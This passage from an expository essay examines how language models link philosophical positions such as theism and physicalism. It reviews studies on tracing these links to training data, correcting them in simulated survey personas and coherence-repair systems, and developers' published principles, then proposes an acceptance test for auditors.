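A positive result would show that co-occurrence can create a link, but existing links might still have another cause. To find out, researchers could remove documents that defend both atheism and physicalism from a pre-training set, replace them with documents that defend only one of the two, and train a small model from scratch. If this model linked the positions less strongly than one trained on the original set, the removed documents would have been part of the cause of the link.

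Yahia and colleagues' work suggests that tracing a model's clusters to its training is feasible, but that the results are easy to misread. They compared models trained on 25 mixtures of text, some of which left out a whole source. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender stereotypes on both of their tests, but racial stereotypes rose on one test and fell on the other. They used one training run per mixture. In a separate comparison of ten runs on identical data, a smaller model's overall score on one of the tests varied by 3.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.7-point effect of filtering one of the mixtures for quality. With a single run, a researcher could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the missing documents.

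## Correcting a model's clusters and deciding what it should tell users

A developer who finds that a model links positions too closely can change the model's sampling, prompt, or training, or the software that processes its output. Any of these can lower the correlation without improving the model's judgement, so the developer also has to check what else changed.

### Simulated people who follow the party line

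The fullest comparison of corrections comes from work on simulated political surveys. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and had the models answer as those people. Two of the models were open, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and the third was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Across three surveys, the simulated people's opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated opinions as in the real ones.

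GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey. It also answered all 14 questions in a single response, whereas the open models answered them separately. It may have been more extreme partly because it fitted later answers to earlier ones.

The usual remedies are to raise the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), to tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or to add a life story to the prompt. These can lower the correlations between answers just by adding noise. Suppose the stable parts of two opinions correlate at 0.5, and stable differences between people make up 80% of the variance in each answer. The answers then correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If noise reduces the stable share to 40%, the correlation between answers falls to 0.20, even though the stable parts still correlate at 0.5.

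To detect this, Bang and colleagues measured test-retest reliability, the correlation between two answers from the same person to the same question. The table shows results for Qwen on the 14-question survey, after adjusting each method's answers to match the real averages within each party. In the first two columns, a value of 1 is the human level.

| Method | Correlation between subjects | Reliability | Correlation error |
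|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personas | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.52 |
| Added life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.46 |
| Ordinary personas made to answer consistently | 1.66 | 0.94 | 2.54 |
| Stable individual differences | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| A second sample of real people | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Correlation error is the square root of the summed squared differences between simulated and real correlations. Over the 91 pairs of questions, an error of 1.10 means a typical difference of about 0.12 per pair, and 2.54 means about 0.27.

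On correlation error alone, the noisy remedies do at least as well as the other simulated groups in the table, but they make simulated people change their answers too often when asked twice. Real people moved from one side of an issue to the other in 8.1% of cases over ten days. With these remedies, Qwen's simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, so a researcher would see more changes of opinion than really occur.

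Noise is only part of the explanation, though. With the remedies, Qwen's answers were 33% to 59% as reliable as people's, but with its ordinary personas they were already only 52% as reliable. On Gemma, the instruction to hold mixed views cut the correlation error from 2.64 to 2.20 while reliability stayed at 90% of the human level. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were at least as reliable as people's with every kind of persona.

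### Stable differences between simulated people

Bang and colleagues' own method randomly assigns each simulated person lasting traits: a level of political engagement, the importance they place on six values such as tradition and security, and any departure from the party line on each subject. One simulated Democrat rarely follows politics and is noticeably more liberal than similar people on banks but noticeably more conservative on taxes. The method gives highly engaged people no departures and the least engaged many, following Converse's finding that politically engaged people have the most consistent opinions.

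The method then sharpens the answers by making the more likely options even more likely. With the chosen setting, a 60–40 split between two options becomes about 94–6. Finally, it adjusts the answers to match published averages, either for the whole population or within each party.

When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90% of human reliability, theirs had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of open model and survey. It closed between about a fifth and two-thirds of the gap between the best rival and a second sample of real people. On GPT-6.1-Sol, their method had the lowest error when the researchers matched only the population averages. When they also matched averages within parties, its error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for the simple instruction. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure to every question on a subject, which made answers within a subject too uniform.

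Two further tests suggest that the improvement comes more from the random numbers than from the model. In the first, adding the same departures directly to the answer probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt, produced most of the gain on Qwen but almost none on Gemma. In the second, the prompt stated departures on only three of the five subjects, and Qwen's answers on the other two were still about 1.5 times as correlated with the rest as real people's, no better than with ordinary personas. Simulating philosophers this way could therefore require a separate departure for each of the 100 survey questions.

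An earlier study, *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024), found a similar limit. It gave each simulated person one real opinion from the person being imitated. With GPT-4o mini, the average error on a six-point scale fell from 1.33 to 1.16 when that opinion was on a related topic, but did not improve when it was on an unrelated one (1.35).

### Why a better simulated public does not settle what a model should believe

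Random departures are useful for simulating a public, which needs many people with different idiosyncrasies. But a model answering users under its own name has one set of credences, and random departures would only make some of them arbitrary. If a developer randomly picked "noticeably more sympathetic to dualism" for a model, the model would have no reason for that opinion.

A simulated public should reproduce human correlations, including those that come from politics, while the model's own credences should be based on reasons. The model should therefore sometimes link claims more tightly than people do, because many people haven't noticed a contradiction in their views.

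Fine-tuning on philosophers' answers has the same limitation, and Shi and Haupt's attempt barely improved the match between particular pairs of views. The reliability test from this research does still apply, because a correction that loosens a link only by making the model's answers less stable has not usefully changed its credences.

### Checking answers against a network of beliefs

Another approach looks for contradictions among a model's answers and repairs them. Contradictions can arise even if every author in the training text is consistent. Suppose three groups of philosophers each write a third of the text, and "physicalism" means physicalism about the mind:

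| | God exists | If God exists, physicalism is false | Physicalism is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christian materialists** | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| **Theistic dualists** | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| **Atheistic physicalists** | Reject | Accept | Accept |

Two-thirds of the text supports each of the three claims, but they can't all be true. A model can still coherently give each claim a credence of two-thirds, because it can be certain that exactly one is false. It contradicts itself only if it asserts every claim that most authors accept.

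Betz and Richardson (2022) tested this explanation in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*. They trained small models on texts by simulated authors, each of whom ranked some objects consistently. The models' confidence in a sentence roughly followed the share of authors who accepted it, provided most authors had a view. Some models violated as many as one in five of the logical constraints on a ranking.

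Betz and Richardson then had the models write out consequences of their own beliefs and trained them on the results. In one group, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%, while more training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), they report that such self-training also moves degrees of belief towards probabilistic coherence. But the 2022 experiment used an artificial language with no true ranking for the models to find, so it could not show that the more coherent models were more accurate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) turns reflective equilibrium into practical algorithms for language models and links it to greater accuracy.

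The repair can also happen outside the model. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that prompts a model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, then for reasons why those reasons might be true, and so on. This produces a network of more than 350 statements per question, connected by rules. A solver then removes the conflicts by reversing true-or-false labels or dropping rules, choosing the changes that go against the model's confidence the least. On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%, while accuracy stayed within about one percentage point.

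In the philosophical example, if the model is least confident that God exists, the solver will reject theism to restore consistency, even though no argument has been given against it. The model also generates the rules. If it has learned from training text that supporters of capitalism accept a biological view of race, it might state that as a rule, and the solver could then enforce a link that the developer wanted to remove. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 REFLEX errors and found that about 30% involved a missing rule and about 10% an incorrect one.

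The method in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks each new answer against all the earlier ones. If they conflict, it identifies a set of answers that can't all be true. A person could then inspect the conflict and decide which answers to give up.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) have several copies of a model debate a question, each with an explicit network of definitions, evidence and claims. The user chooses the debate's standards of knowledge, logic and ethics, which at least makes those commitments visible. But no claim can be stronger than its weakest support, so a poor argument limits a claim's strength even when the claim also has a good one.

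Their score for an overall thesis can also reward large packages. By default it is the average strength of the supporting claims multiplied by n ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of claims. One claim of strength 0.8 gives a score of 0.40, and four such claims give 0.64. The increase makes sense if the claims are independent arguments, but not if they all restate the same argument.

Removing contradictions also won't make links the right strength. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for the probability of an event, both directly and through conditional probabilities that should give the same result. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent, with an average gap of 1.5 percentage points. It is also the model whose simulated people followed the party line most closely. The tasks are different, but the results are compatible because a model can be perfectly coherent while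 treating two unrelated claims as almost the same question.

Training a model directly for consistent beliefs is harder. *VAL-Bench* (2025) notes that researchers lack ways to measure contradiction and logical consequence inside a neural network. A simpler option is to have the model consider related questions together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a model's stated probabilities. If a model gave 0.55 to physicalism and 0.55 to immaterial souls, someone could sell it a half-unit bet on each, collect 0.55 in total and never pay out more than 0.50.

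This test needs no answer key, so it suits philosophy. Andrews and Sarkar used it on forecasts of stock returns. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 possible events at once, rather than in separate conversations, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. But a user who asks only one question would still get the uncorrected answer.

### What developers' written instructions ask for

Developers also try to shape a model's answers through published principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes it, avoids a fixed ethical framework and recommends "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Metaethics has no agreed answers, so an auditor can't check a model's calibration there by comparing its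 credences with outcomes. The auditor can still check whether the credences are consistent with each other.

The quoted standard also doesn't specify how the positions are linked. In the uploading example, the user's chance of survival was either 30% or 40% depending on that link, even though the uncertainty about each position was the same.

The constitution endorses some values together. An article in Lawfare describes its ethics as Western and liberal, citing its emphasis on privacy, autonomy, individual wellbeing and democratic institutions. A company can reasonably choose such values for its product. But it should distinguish values it chose to combine from positions it thinks the evidence links, because training a model to respect autonomy could also change its answers about free will or personal identity. An auditor should also check which document applies, since Anthropic's *Claude's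 Constitution* (2026) says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version, which include taking an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and expressing uncertainty. None of these rules determines whether a model's credence in one position should depend on its credence in another. Thinking in terms of a spectrum may even encourage treating positions as packages, because a line from one worldview to its opposite has no obvious place for a Christian materialist or for a dualist who thinks computers could be conscious.

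*Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that OpenAI's models improved significantly on a set of challenging examples that test how well they follow the Model Spec. Examples that each cover one question can show whether a model treats that question fairly, but finding unwanted links between positions requires examples that deliberately pair questions.

### Three forms of answer

Suppose the user from the uploading example asks whether she would survive. Using the invented credences from earlier, the model could give her a single answer, that she probably wouldn't, with a 40% chance of survival. She can act on that answer, but it doesn't show her which assumptions produced the number. If millions of people ask the same model, one mistaken assumption misleads all of them in the same direction.

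A survey of views would describe the main theories and perhaps how many philosophers accept each. It helps a user who wants to learn the subject, and it puts less pressure on her to agree with the model. But it can suggest that she has to choose one of the listed theories. She may also mistake the share of philosophers who accept a claim for the probability that it's true. For example, 67% of philosophers with a psychological view of identity counted teletransportation as survival, but this doesn't mean that a traveller has a 67% chance of surviving if that view is true.

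A conditional answer states what follows from each assumption. The best assumption to start with is the one that changes the result most:

| Assumption | Chance of survival if true | Chance of survival if false |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity is enough | 80% | 0% |
| Physicalism is true | 52% | 25% |

The model should therefore begin with the assumption that continuity is enough. A user who is already sure of this can see that the remaining doubt is whether the upload would be conscious. A user who rejects the assumption can still accept the conditional statement, so people who disagree about the conclusion can check the same reasoning.

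Conditional answers also have drawbacks. Each new assumption doubles the number of cases, and a model could use them to avoid ever giving an opinion. They can also make a bad inference look logical, as in "if you support capitalism, you should accept a biological view of race". The model needs an argument for each conditional it states, and it should specify whether the conclusion must follow or only becomes more likely.

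For most contested questions, a good default is for the model to give the conditional that matters most, then an overall credence if the user asks for one or has to make a decision. It can then add survey results, labelled as facts about philosophers. On divisive political questions, a developer may prefer that the model not volunteer its own view, but the model can still give the conditional.

Existing tests give developers little help with this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 75% compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 19% tested whether a model could adapt to a different moral outlook on request, a skill close to the one conditional answers require.

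### A short acceptance test

Before running the test, the developer should write down which conditional credences they would accept and why. The auditor then tests the model before and after the correction, using the prompt and reasoning settings that users will have, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's measured beliefs change as it reasons. The numerical limits below are suggestions.

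1. **Coherence.** For each pair of positions, the auditor compares the model's direct credence with the one its conditional credences imply, using three wordings. Gaps of 8, −7 and −1 percentage points average out to zero and suggest noise, while gaps of 7, 8 and 6 suggest a lasting inconsistency. The model passes if no average gap exceeds 5 points. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a failure can mean either that the underlying beliefs conflict or that the method doesn't measure them faithfully, so the auditor should try another method before blaming the model.

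2. **Strength of links.** The conditional credences must fall within the developer's range. For physicalism on the assumption that God exists, that might be 0.05 to 0.40. For capitalism and the biological view of race, assuming one claim should change the other no more than it does for a pair with no known connection.

3. **Stability.** When the auditor repeats a question in a new conversation, the corrected model should not change sides more often than the original did.

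4. **Knowledge of people.** The model should still predict that philosophers who support capitalism are more likely to accept a biological view of race. A correction that removes this knowledge has made the model worse at describing philosophers.

5. **Irrelevant remarks.** In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, a user's comment that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made forecasts less coherent. The auditor adds a similar comment, and in another run has the user mention an unrelated philosophical opinion. Neither should move the model's credences by more than they vary between ordinary runs.

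6. **Answers to users.** The auditor asks ordinary questions, such as whether someone would survive uploading, and compares the conditionals in the replies with the credences from the second test. If the model gives physicalism a credence of 0.30 when it assumes that God exists, but tells users that God's existence would rule physicalism out, it fails.
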